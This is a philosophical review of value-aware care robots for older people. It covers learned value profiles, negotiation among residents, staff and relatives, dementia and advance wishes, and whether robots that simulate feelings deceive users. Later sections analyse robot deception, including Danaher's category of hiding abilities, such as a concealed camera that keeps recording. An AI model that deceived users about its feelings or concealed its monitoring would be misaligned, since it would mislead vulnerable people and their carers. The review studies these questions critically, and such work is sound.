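Edith always answers no and Rosa always answers yes. A week later, both refuse the same tablet. Compared with dropping the subject, telling the nurse scores +2 on health, −1 on autonomy and −1 on privacy. The robot multiplies each score by the weight the user gives that value, and tells the nurse if the total is above zero. The total is 2*H* − *A* − *P*, where *H*, *A* and *P* are the user's weights for health, autonomy and privacy. If the tablet is a heart drug, the health score doubles to +4.

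| | Edith | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after three answers (*A*, *H*, *P*) | 14, 4, 12 | 6, 16, 8 |
| Ordinary tablet | −18: drop the subject | +18: tell the nurse |
| Heart drug | −10: drop the subject | +50: tell the nurse |
| Heart drug, with health counted as at least 7 | +2: tell the nurse | +50: tell the nurse |

The profiles produce the individual treatment that Misselhorn wants, but after three short questions Edith's robot also doesn't report a missed heart drug. The last row therefore sets a minimum of 7 for the learned weight on health. With this minimum, the robot tells the nurse when Edith misses her heart drug but not when she misses her ordinary tablet, because 2 × 7 − 14 − 12 = −12, which is still negative.

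A minimum of 6 would have left the robot silent about the heart drug too, so whoever picks the number makes the kind of decision that the Andersons would give to ethicists. The minimum is also a weak safeguard, because two more answers like Edith's earlier ones would raise autonomy and privacy to 30 points together. The total for the heart drug would then fall to 4 × 7 − 30 = −2, and the robot would drop the subject again despite the minimum. A rule that the robot always reports a missed heart drug would not weaken in this way. Edith could still cancel either protection if, as Misselhorn proposes, she can override the robot at any time. Designers who want the nurse to know regardless would have to limit her power to override it.

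### What value-aware robots can do so far

Giulio Antonio Abbo and Tony Belpaeme, robotics researchers at Ghent University, are trying to build home robots that recognise their users' values and act on them. In *Values in Social Robots*, they propose a three-level architecture. The lowest level runs the sensors and motors, the middle combines information and controls the robot's actions, and the highest supervises and adjusts its behaviour. The design borrows from global neuronal workspace theory, an account of how consciousness arises from the interaction of different parts of the brain.

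A language model at the highest level would use common-sense knowledge to interpret events in the home. It could also store the user's values as written descriptions. Because nobody can verify how a language model reaches its conclusions, Abbo and Belpaeme are also considering a formal model whose reasoning people can inspect. They define a value as a preference over states of the world, which could include preferring a dim hallway. This broad definition suits everyday situations, but a robot that treats every preference as a value may give too much weight to a passing mood.

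*Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme, 2026) demonstrates some of these ideas in a real living room. A small wheeled robot imitating a vacuum cleaner turned on the spot and took ten pictures. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, identified people, pets and activities, reasoned in writing about comfort, safety and the time of day, and decided whether the robot should clean, wait or return to the charging station. The robot put off cleaning while someone watched television, because of the noise, but started when the same person was looking at a phone. It held back near a dog, which it might have hurt or frightened.

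Abbo and colleagues observed these decisions but did not measure their quality. The robot also had no value profile. Its instructions were to respect "the homeowner's values" but did not specify them, so the model relied on what homeowners usually want. Someone who reads on her phone and hates noise would still have got the vacuum cleaner. Abbo and colleagues plan to let users add their habits and preferences by voice or text. No one appears to have tested a learned value profile yet with frail older people, for whom Misselhorn designed the moral avatar.

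There is a little evidence on whether people want such a robot. For the 2023 pilot study *Users’ Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme asked 17 people from northern Italy to design a value-aware home robot. Most of the twelve designs included rules that the robot could never break, such as not harming people. Nine included an owner or administrator whom the robot would obey if orders conflicted. Participants also wanted their data processed at home and kept from outside companies. Two groups suggested teaching the robot values by voice, and one suggested letting it infer them from its sensors. The participants were aged 15 to 29, and few had thought about a robot's values before, so their wishes are weak evidence of what an 85-year-old would want.

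### The values already in the model

Edith's robot started with equal weights, but a language model starts with values from its training. In *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (June 2023), Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues asked 222 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed with answers to 20 household situations, such as a guest asking about the family's finances. GPT-4 averaged 8.19 and Google's PaLM 2 8.23, compared with 7.67 for the human answers. Two other models scored 5.25 or less.

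High average agreement does not mean that a model suits a particular person. Asked whether a child might bring a snack against the mother's wishes, a 67-year-old man sided with the child. Abbo and colleagues note that most people would consider this inappropriate, but that he may have wanted to spoil the child out of affection. A robot that gave the most widely approved answer would represent him badly. Abbo and colleagues also found that the models leaned towards American habits. Most models treated breaking spaghetti before cooking it as acceptable, though many Italians would frown on it.

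A home robot must also notice when something important is happening. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, showed twelve pictures of domestic scenes to 14 people and to five models available in May 2024, and asked what needed attention. The best model matched the most common human answer 42% of the time. One model's answer to a picture of a man crying in the shower stressed the importance of a clean bathroom. But in some of the mismatches, the models' answers were better. Most people only pointed out the woman who had slipped in a bathroom, while the answers from most models expressed concern for her health.

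Models have improved greatly since then, but their values still fit some people better than others. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question they calculated

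alignment = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of answer options)

For example, if a person chooses 3 on a ten-point scale and the model chooses 5, the alignment is 0.8. The models' average alignment ranged from about 0.58 to 0.75 on the questions they all answered. Alignment was higher for richer and more educated people, and for people in more Western countries. It also varied with religion and occupation. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that the earlier GPT models they examined had values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

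These surveys compare people's answers with a model's own, but a moral avatar would have to estimate someone else's values. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, reports a study in which models also showed a Western slant in that task, as they had difficulty estimating the moral values of people outside the West. A robot may therefore need to ask more questions to learn the values of a poor, religious or non-Western user than those of a user whose values resemble the model's defaults.

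Such defaults would matter less if users could easily correct them, but this is hard with at least some models used in robotics. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten such models on 8,707 artificial household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that served different values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy.

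Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched the action they would have chosen anyway, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted with that choice. Random guessing would have achieved about 20%. Many models failed even when they could correctly identify which value an action served. A robot running on one of these models could be told that Edith puts privacy first and still follow her to the bathroom door.

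Most of the ten models are small, with two to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest on part of their collection, its success in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not seen. It still failed about one time in five, and the test scenes were artificial and much like those it had trained on.

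### Wishes shaped by dependence, and values that change

Even if these technical problems were solved and the robot followed its user's stated values exactly, those values might still reflect her circumstances more than what she would want in better ones. Nussbaum and others use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences deformed by poverty, oppression or other bad conditions. Misselhorn gives the example of old people who feel useless to society and no longer believe they deserve certain treatments. A robot would record such a person as caring little about her health and stop encouraging her to look after it.

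Misselhorn does not think this justifies letting experts decide instead. She wants researchers to discuss such distortions with older people in interviews and focus groups, and she expects the list of capabilities to help, because people are entitled to these capabilities whether or not they ask for them. This is a good way to protect the list of values, but it does less for the weights, which each user sets later by answering the scenarios alone with the robot. A minimum weight for health would limit the harm, but it would also apply to a confident user who has thought hard about the risks and accepts them.

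Values can also change for good reasons. Someone who has just had a serious fall may care more about safety than she did before, and Misselhorn includes constant revision for this reason. But it is hard to decide how fast the robot should learn. If it adjusts the profile by two points after every answer, a user who is irritable for a week can erase a record of values she has held for decades. A robot that learns more slowly may keep treating a woman who has become frightened as the risk-taker she used to be. A user's overrides can also be ambiguous. When Rosa tells the robot to keep quiet about one tablet, she may be revising her view of privacy, or she may just dislike that nurse. The robot could ask her why before it changes the profile, although frequent questions would be tiresome.

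### Learning about a person without spying on her

Misselhorn prefers asking users about explicit scenarios, partly because inferring their values from their behaviour would mean collecting data that could violate the privacy they want the robot to respect. Users who answer questions at least know what they have told the robot.

This protection weakens as the robot becomes more capable. To apply Edith's profile, the robot has to recognise when privacy is at stake. In the Ghent demonstration, this meant photographing the living room and having OpenAI's model interpret the pictures. Abbo and colleagues suggest using models that run in the home, which would ease the problem, but they have not yet tried this. The profile is also sensitive because it might reveal, for example, that a woman would rather risk a fall than accept help, which would interest her insurer or a son who wants her to move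 into a care home. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) lists profiling among the concerns collected from 43 publications on robots in healthcare, education and the home.

### A robot that influences the values it learns

The same review lists manipulation and emotional dependence as concerns. Abbo and colleagues argue that some values emerge only during interaction with a robot and change over time, so designers cannot record all of them before the robot arrives. But if the interaction changes a person's values, the robot is partly learning from its own influence.

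This can happen even if no one intends to manipulate the user. The wording of a scenario may make one answer sound more sensible. A robot that checks on Rosa every hour may make her more anxious about her health, and her next answers would then justify more checks. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots in aged care* that designers' choices shape older people's options, and that allowing this fails to respect older people. On this view, a user who picks between two responses on a screen has less control than she seems to, because someone else wrote both.

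Some designers want a robot to influence its user. In the European project for which Sorell and Draper developed their framework, engineers worked on a home robot whose tablet showed a displeased-looking face when the user was impatient or too insistent. The engineers wanted to help people who live alone keep up their social skills. That may be a good aim, but a user who softens her orders to avoid the disapproving face gives the robot misleading evidence about how much she wants what she asks for.

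Misselhorn relies on the user's power to override and correct the robot. This works when the robot has misread her wishes, because she can see that it is acting against them. It works less well when months of conversation with the robot have changed her wishes, since she then has no reason to object. One partial remedy would be to keep her original answers and have a person she trusts go through the same scenarios with her from time to time, without the robot present. A large difference between the old and new answers would give them a reason to discuss what had changed, though it would not prove manipulation.

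## The view that users, relatives and care staff should settle the values together

Misselhorn designed the moral avatar for one person living at home with one robot. In a care home, residents share a robot, nurses work alongside it and relatives meet it when they visit. If the robot lets a resident walk back from therapy alone because she values her independence, a nurse may have to leave other residents to look for her. Some ethicists and designers therefore want residents, relatives and staff to settle the robot's values together and revise them as circumstances change.

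### Care as a relationship

This view draws on care ethics, a moral theory that starts from people's dependence on one another rather than from the independent individual. The care ethicist Joan Tronto divides care into four stages, each with its own value. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) summarises her scheme: caring about someone takes attentiveness, caring for them takes responsibility, giving care takes competence, and receiving care involves responsiveness. For example, a nurse notices that a resident has stopped eating, accepts that she should help and knows how, and the resident's response shows her whether the help is working.

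*Care ethics and the transformation of care* (2026) argues that attentiveness means understanding another person's need as a moral claim on oneself, whereas robots such as PARO and Pepper only detect and react to cues. If so, a robot cannot take over a caring relationship, and designers should ask how it changes the relationships around it, including those involving staff and relatives. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* reports that some care workers felt robots were monitoring their work. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (2025) warns that relatives could use a telepresence robot to intrude on an older person's privacy.

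### Turning values into design requirements

Value sensitive design is a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it for computing. As Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021) explain in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, designers move back and forth between three kinds of investigation:

- conceptual: they identify everyone the technology will affect and define the values at stake;
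- empirical: they study how those people understand the values, for example through interviews;
- technical: they examine which features of the technology support or obstruct the values.

Designers can then turn these values into norms, as in Dignum and colleagues' method, and turn the norms into specific requirements. For example, the value of privacy could lead to the norm that a robot enters a bedroom only with permission, and then to the requirement that it knocks, explains why it has come and waits for an answer.

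Critics object that the method offers no clear way to distinguish moral values from preferences, or to justify ranking one value above another. For example, if four nurses want a camera and one resident does not, researchers can learn about the disagreement through interviews but cannot use them to determine who is right.

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe responds with care-centred value sensitive design, which uses Tronto's four values as criteria for judging a robot. She calls the fourth reciprocity, to emphasise that care goes in both directions. Designers describe the setting, the people involved, the type of robot, the care activity and how the four values appear in it, then compare the activity with and without the robot. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2016) add that designers need to understand an activity before they decide what a robot should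 do in it.

A therapist who walks a resident to the therapy room may notice that the resident is limping, take responsibility for getting them there safely, know how to steady them, and slow down when asked. If a robot only leads the way, the resident still gets to the room, but nobody notices the limp. The designers should either build the robot to detect and report such problems or leave the walk to a person.

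The care-centred version gives designers grounds for rejecting a popular but bad design. Whether it works in practice is unclear. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) found no empirical study that had followed the full method, and Landuyt's *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026) still describes it as a theoretical model without practical tools.

### Relational autonomy

In *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, Li (2022) argues that value sensitive design usually treats autonomy as self-determination and self-sufficiency. One example is KOMPAÏ, a European care robot that sends health data to clinicians, supports people as they walk and makes video calls. A woman who can lean on the robot no longer has to wait for a carer, but she loses a conversation with that carer.

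Li makes three criticisms of this individualistic idea of autonomy. It treats people as if they existed apart from their relationships. It makes decision-making all or nothing, although a person with dementia may still be able to make some decisions, and many competent people prefer to decide with others. It also reflects Western values, whereas doctors in Japan, for example, strongly prefer to involve the family when they disclose a diagnosis. Li instead proposes relational autonomy, the ability to make and carry out one's own decisions while considering one's social circumstances. A robot designed for it would help the resident, her family and her clinicians decide together.

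Li also interviewed five residents and eight caregivers in a nursing home in Suzhou, China, about what makes care good. The interviewees emphasised human bonding, attentiveness, respect and prompt help. The interviews support the argument only weakly, because the quoted remarks about bonding all come from caregivers. One resident complained that nobody came for at least ten minutes after they rang the bell in an emergency, which suggests that the resident wanted reliable help as much as closer relationships.

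Deciding together can also hide pressure. Li cites patients who chose to spend their last days in hospital to spare their families, regardless of their own preferences. Such a choice may be a considered act of love or an adaptive preference of the kind Nussbaum describes. A robot that recorded only the family's joint decision could not distinguish between the two.

### A robot that escorts residents to therapy

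Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people in a Swiss nursing home about a planned escort robot. Staff would send it to find a resident, remind her of her therapy appointment, guide her to the room, keep her company on the way and hand her over to the therapist. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

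In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants first explained what mattered to them in each task, with and without a robot. They then chose the three most important values for each task from 14 cards, each defining one value. The values were autonomy, calmness, competence, courtesy, curiosity, empathy, fairness, helpfulness, privacy, respect, responsibility, safety, trust and wellbeing. Zhong and Schmiedel also held two focus groups, one with staff and a bystander, and another in which they demonstrated a real robot to three residents accompanied by a carer.

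Participants chose every card at least once, and their answers added eight more values: care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality, perceived control, humour and mindfulness. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy ranked much lower, perhaps because it mattered mainly when a resident refused therapy, while safety mattered throughout. Zhong and Schmiedel count mentions for all the groups together, but the interviews show what each group cared about. Some of the points below come from one or two people.

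| Group | What its members emphasised |
|---|---|
| Residents | Choosing which of the robot's services to use; respect and fair treatment; confidentiality; a robot that notices whether they want to talk |
| Caregivers | Safety; efficient scheduling; teamwork with the robot; news of any problem |
| Therapists | A robot sturdy enough to lean on; efficient scheduling; being told when a resident refuses therapy |
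| Relatives | Reassurance for the resident; a robot with polite authority; keeping family matters out of its conversation |
| Bystanders | Humour; conversation based on what the resident tells the robot, not on a file |

Zhong and Schmiedel found four conflicts. One is between a resident's autonomy and care for her health when she refuses therapy. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her before accepting the refusal, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. But all groups agreed that the resident has the final say. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot explain the benefits of therapy, accept her refusal and notify the staff.

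Autonomy conflicts with safety when a resident wants to return to her room alone. One caregiver said that safety comes first because some residents cannot judge the danger. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot discuss the matter with her, accept her decision and notify staff, who could then step in. Of the two residents who explained why they would go back alone, one did not want to tell the robot where to go and the other did not want to burden it. If the robot recorded that both valued independence, it would be wrong about the second, who might accept an escort once someone explained that robots do not get tired.

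Small talk creates a conflict between privacy and individuality. Participants wanted the robot to have personal conversations, but all three relatives opposed giving it information about the family. Under the proposed solution, the robot would talk about current events, discuss personal topics only if the resident raises them, and change the subject if the conversation becomes sensitive.

Privacy also conflicts with collaboration. Caregivers wanted reports on residents' physical and psychological condition, but one resident said trust depended on the robot keeping what it heard confidential. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot ask for consent before passing on health information.

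These solutions are not fully consistent. A resident who feels unwell could stop the robot from telling a nurse, but a resident who refuses therapy could not, even if she refuses because she feels unwell. Zhong and Schmiedel also worked out the solutions themselves, so the study does not show that residents, relatives and staff would reach them by negotiating. However, it found that people with different interests in one nursing home agreed on who should make the final decision about therapy.

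### The bathroom camera

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, found a sharper disagreement. They asked 22 caregivers and 25 nurses and other medical staff in South Korea about Mr A, who has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so his care robot can monitor him, but he does not want to be monitored while he undresses. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 to 7. All three differences are statistically significant.

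| Question | Caregivers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot's observation harm his dignity (1) or serve his treatment (7)? | 6.05 | 4.88 |
| If he asks the robot to stop filming, should it continue (1) or stop at once (7)? | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Is his privacy (1) or fall detection (7) more important? | 6.41 | 5.48 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that caregivers see observing and filming as part of their job, like keeping records. The two groups agreed more about a man who refuses his lunchtime medicine because it makes him sleepy. Both opposed stopping the reminders immediately, averaging 3.09 and 3.20 out of 7. Many participants wanted the robot to offer the medicine at least three times, then record the refusal and notify medical staff or a guardian.

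In response to the bathroom case, Kim and colleagues changed how their robot, Dori, uses its camera. Software locates 33 points on the user's body in each image and works out their posture from 17 of them, such as the shoulders, hips and knees. Dori can then recognise a fall and log it without storing any pictures. Nobody can later look at photographs of Mr A undressed, but a camera still points at him while he undresses, which is what he objected to.

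When a user tells Dori to turn the camera off, the robot explains why it is monitoring him and stops if he refuses again. During some tasks for caregivers, it asks up to three times. Kim and colleagues based these settings on caregivers' answers because the robot takes over part of their work. Caregivers were the group less willing to let Mr A stop the filming. Kim and colleagues asked no older people, and assumed that older people's goals would be the same as their families'.

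A checklist can help designers notice what such a study leaves out. Abbo and colleagues reviewed 43 publications, had two focus groups of ethics experts discuss the resulting list, and turned it into the HRI Value Compass, a web tool for researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI). The concerns they collected include whether people can afford the robot, whether using it feels humiliating, whether it invades bystanders' privacy and whether mistreating it encourages bad behaviour. According to the tool's safety page, *Welfare*, fall detection can conflict with autonomy when it involves surveillance or alerts to other people. The page also mentions limits on use, such as keeping a child from using a robot at night. All 43 publications were written by researchers working in North America or Western Europe, and experts rather than users reviewed the list, so designers would still need to ask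 the residents.

### When present wishes conflict with earlier values

Negotiation is hardest when a resident with dementia no longer wants what they used to want. In one invented case, a retired engineer tells his care home that its robot must never call his daughter just because he is lonely. He has always valued his independence and does not want to burden her. Five years later he has dementia and asks the robot to call her several times a day.

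The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give priority to the earlier instruction. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we should respect people's choices because autonomy protects their ability to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He finds it inadequate to say that people usually know best what is good for them, because we also let them do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. In his view, someone with serious dementia can no longer shape his life in this way, so his present wishes matter for his comfort but carry no authority of their own. The decisions he made while competent remain binding, a principle Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

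Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document saying he should not be given blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. If he pleads for a transfusion while he is competent, he has changed his mind and doctors should give it to him. But if an accident has left him deranged and he then asks for one, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy, because he can no longer revoke his decision.

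Dworkin later distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests in seeing what one values become real. Critical interests can outlast a person's awareness of them. *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a dead sailor for whose sake it still makes sense to preserve his beloved boat. On this view, the robot should comfort the engineer without calling his daughter. This applies only if he has lost the general ability to live by coherent values and did not change his mind before then. If his dementia were mild and his wishes reasonably stable, he would still be in charge of his life.

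The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made now can affect only the present and future, so carers should do what is best for the person as he is now. She also argues that dementia may change someone's psychology so much that he is no longer the same person, and that his earlier self would then have no right to control him. Dworkin believes that identity survives dementia, but admits that many of his conclusions would fail if it did not. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that carers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and participate in their lives. By the same reasoning, the robot should call the engineer's daughter if talking to her comforts him, but not if every call leaves him more upset.

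In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests or be autonomous. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. The engineer may value staying close to his daughter, yet be too confused to use a phone. Other people should then help him act on what he values. An assistive robot could do this well by storing her number, telling him she rang at noon and calling her when she is free.

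If he could no longer value anything, and said her name only out of agitation, his earlier instruction might regain some authority. But Jaworska argues in the encyclopedia entry that even then, a substantial present interest should outweigh a relatively minor earlier one.

For most of what a social robot does, a person's present wishes should outweigh earlier ones. Dworkin's argument is most persuasive for decisions that affect the shape of a whole life, whereas a phone call is minor and the family can reconsider it next week. The engineer's instruction was also partly meant to protect his daughter, so staff can ask her whether she wants the calls. If she would welcome one every evening, much of the reason for the instruction disappears. Negotiation works better here than a theory that considers only her father's earlier and present wishes, because it also takes hers into account.

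### Advance statements and proxies in a value profile

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual approach in law and medical ethics when a patient cannot make a medical decision. A proxy, who decides on the patient's behalf, first follows any advance directive, a statement the patient made while competent about future decisions. Without one, the proxy tries to work out what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. If too little is known about the patient's values, the proxy decides according to the patient's best interests.

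A value profile could follow the same order if it recorded the source and date of every entry. It should also separate instructions, such as "Do not call my daughter", from the reasons behind them, such as "I don't want to burden her", which may no longer apply. An old statement may not mention robots, so a proxy would have to interpret it. For example, the proxy might have to decide whether a woman who refused cameras would also have refused a sensor that records only the positions of her joints.

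Staff could record the engineer's present wishes as separate entries, so that his daily requests do not gradually erase his earlier instruction. The robot could alert the proxy and staff when the two conflict, and they could decide what to do. Staff should also label the proxy's own preferences as the proxy's. The engineer's daughter has a personal stake in how often the robot calls her, and her wish for fewer calls is not evidence of what her father wants.

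Young children have never been able to make such decisions, so a proxy cannot work out what they would have chosen when competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that proxies should still consider what a child cares about, such as painting, dancing or particular relationships. The child's wishes do not settle the decision, because she may not realise that getting one thing she wants would destroy another. A therapy robot's profile could therefore include the child's own values while a guardian made the final decision.

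### Whether institutions would outvote the resident

The main objection to settling values together is that the participants are not equals. The care home chooses the robot and employs the staff, and the resident depends on both. Only five of Zhong and Schmiedel's 23 participants were residents, and every other group wanted the robot to try to persuade residents who refused therapy. Kim and colleagues consulted no older people. A resident who is tired, or afraid of seeming difficult, may agree to a camera because everyone else at the table wants it.

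Supporters can reply that negotiation need not mean voting. Van Wynsberghe's criteria give designers a reason to reject a camera that everyone except the resident wants, because the camera would leave her unable to guide her own care. Umbrello and colleagues add autonomy, avoiding harm, fairness and explicability, which they take from the European Commission's expert group on AI and which apply whatever the participants prefer. A majority may also give way, as in the Swiss nursing home, where the groups that outnumbered the residents still gave them the final say about therapy.

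This reply works only if the resident has some protection before the discussion begins, such as a veto over what the robot does in her own room and an advocate who does not work for the care home. Within the care home's legal duties, staff could still bargain with her over matters that affect other residents, such as how long she keeps the robot. But someone has to set the veto in advance, as the Andersons would set a robot's principles, because the other participants could bargain it away if it were left to negotiation.

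With that protection, the resident who refuses her evening tablet could agree beforehand with her nurse and daughter that the robot will remind her twice, warn her that it is going to tell the nurse, and then do so. She would then have less reason to see the report as a betrayal. If she rejects all reporting, the robot should respect her veto when the tablet is a vitamin. But if it is a heart drug, the nurse may have a duty to know about the refusal, and discussion won't remove the conflict between that duty and her veto.

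## The view that simulated feelings should be limited, whatever the user prefers

Suppose the resident who refuses her evening tablet has a robot that says it loves her and would be sad if she fell ill. She enjoys this and takes the tablet to please the robot, and her nurse and daughter are delighted. A robot that followed her values would keep saying these things, and a meeting of residents, relatives and staff would have no disagreement to resolve. Some ethicists would still object that the robot feels nothing, so she is acting on a false impression. They want designers to limit simulated feelings even when the user welcomes them.

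Some supporters of this view think it is wrong in itself to live with the illusion that a robot has feelings, while others object only to the illusion's harmful effects. Critics reply that a robot that simulates feelings deceives nobody, or that it may deceive people for their own good.

### A duty to see the world accurately

Sparrow wrote *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) in response to Sony's AIBO, a plastic robot dog with six programmed "emotions". Sony advertised it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some roboticists hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely older people.

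Sparrow argues that a real dog has experiences, so its owner can share a walk with it, be kind to it and receive its affection. A robot dog has no experiences, so nobody can be kind to it any more than to a rock. Its owner can get similar rewards only by believing, at least subconsciously, that it returns her love. Sparrow thinks we have a duty to ourselves to see the world accurately. He calls this duty weak, because some self-deception does people good, but he thinks it still forbids us to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship because of a delusion.

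Sparrow judges designers more harshly than owners. An owner may merely be foolish, but a company acts unethically if it builds a robot so that people will form such attachments, and perhaps even if it only foresees them. The owner's enjoyment does not excuse the company. Sparrow imagines connecting our grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are dancing and skiing while they lie in a drab nursing home. He thinks few people would accept this, even if the grandparents agreed. He does not object to giving an older relative a robot as a toy, like a television or a spinning top.

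*Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* answers Sparrow by comparing affection for robot pets with feelings about fictional characters. A widow who talks fondly to her robot need not secretly believe that it cares, just as a reader who cries over a novel does not secretly believe that its heroine exists. This is a good reply for people who know what the robot is, but not for those who take it for a living animal. Sparrow's argument has a different weakness in their case, because a duty to see the world accurately hardly applies to someone whose illness prevents her from doing so, which leaves only the duties of the people around her.

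### Deception that does harm

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, rely on consequences instead. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A robot deceives a person if its appearance or behaviour gives her a false belief, whether or not anyone intended this.
2. Present robots are not alive, feel nothing and care about nobody.
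3. Some of them look and behave in ways that lead people to believe otherwise.
4. These robots therefore deceive people.
5. Deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, however good the intentions behind it.
6. Robots that seem to care or understand may well cause such harm, especially to young children and vulnerable older people.
7. Developers and sellers share responsibility for harmful deception that they should have foreseen.

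They defend the first step with examples from nature and dementia care. Birds leave the edible viceroy butterfly alone because it looks like the inedible monarch, though nobody planned to deceive them. Toy makers design baby dolls for children, but some people with dementia believe the dolls are real babies, try to feed them and even give up their beds for them.

The sixth step covers two kinds of risk, one of which comes from believing that the robot cares. An older person may neglect her friends for it, worry about it, follow its bad advice or tell it secrets that its makers pass on. Her relatives may visit less because they think it meets her need for company. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), a polemic against robot dogs, makes the same complaint. The Sharkeys also fear that babies left with robots for long periods would not form secure attachments to people, and that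 older children might come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them.

The other risk is that people overestimate what the robot understands. A school might let it judge whether a child is misbehaving, or parents might trust it to tell whether a child is cutting paper or poking scissors into a toaster. Machines interpret such scenes much better than they did in 2020, but a robot that talks fluently may also lead people to trust it more than they should.

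Much of this is speculative, as the Sharkeys admit, because it would be unethical to test it by leaving babies with only robots for company. Their evidence on infants comes from Romanian orphanages and from experiments in which young monkeys had only wire or cloth "mothers". These cases show what happens when human care is missing, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a robot that supplements it.

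The Sharkeys' argument from harm permits more than Sparrow's does. They accept robots that entertain people who know how the robots work, and they acknowledge evidence that PARO can improve vulnerable people's wellbeing. Their argument would also give them no reason to object to a deceptive robot that proved harmless.

### Whether a robot can deceive without a deceiver

*Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (Sorell and Draper, 2017) discusses British principles for robotics, including one that robots should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper hold that deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", in particular the belief that the robot is a real person or animal. On this view, PARO does not deceive people, because it can comfort them without anyone intending them to think it is a live seal, and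 even intentional deception is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates someone for selfish ends.

This fits ordinary speech better than the Sharkeys' definition, since few people would accuse a doll maker of deceiving a woman with dementia. But it gives little guidance to a manufacturer that later learns what its customers believe. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whom the Sharkeys cite, argues that a machine that says "I love you" always deceives, because it has no such feeling. He adds that its makers can foresee this without intending it. If hundreds of families told a company about the misunderstanding and the company changed nothing, its original good intentions would be a poor excuse.

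Mark Coeckelbergh disputes the view that robots deceive passive users. He compares robots to a magic show, in which the magician and the audience create the illusion together, and the audience knows it is watching a trick. The Sharkeys reply that the comparison fits people who understand robots, but not very young children or people with cognitive impairments. Carli adds in *Social robotics and deception* that designers build in the lifelike features, so users are not simply imagining them. For example, some designers deliberately make robots clumsy so that they seem to need help.

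In an earlier article on children, *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) explain why a child has less reason to think of a robot as make-believe than a toy. She gives her teddy bear its voice and knows that she is pretending, and a puppet goes limp when the puppeteer leaves. But a robot keeps moving and responding when she is alone with it.

Coeckelbergh's account still describes many adults well, including some with dementia. In *Social Robots for People with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies and found that people often moved between seeing a robot as a machine and seeing it as a living thing. One person called PARO a friendly little seal but also said, while scratching its stomach, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet."

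Wang and colleagues define deception in a way that allows for this. A robot deceives someone when her quick, automatic reaction leads her to mistake its nature and her slower reasoning fails to correct the mistake. It does not deceive someone who knows it is a machine and plays along. The same robot could therefore deceive a person in the morning but not in the afternoon, so a designer could not tell whether it was deceptive by examining only the robot.

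### Feelings a robot lacks and abilities it hides

The philosopher John Danaher classifies robot deceptions by what they misrepresent. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes:

- external state deception, about the world outside the robot, such as telling a patient that her daughter has phoned when she has not;
- superficial state deception, about a feeling or ability the robot lacks, such as cooing as if it were pleased;
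- hidden state deception, which conceals an ability the robot has, such as turning its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

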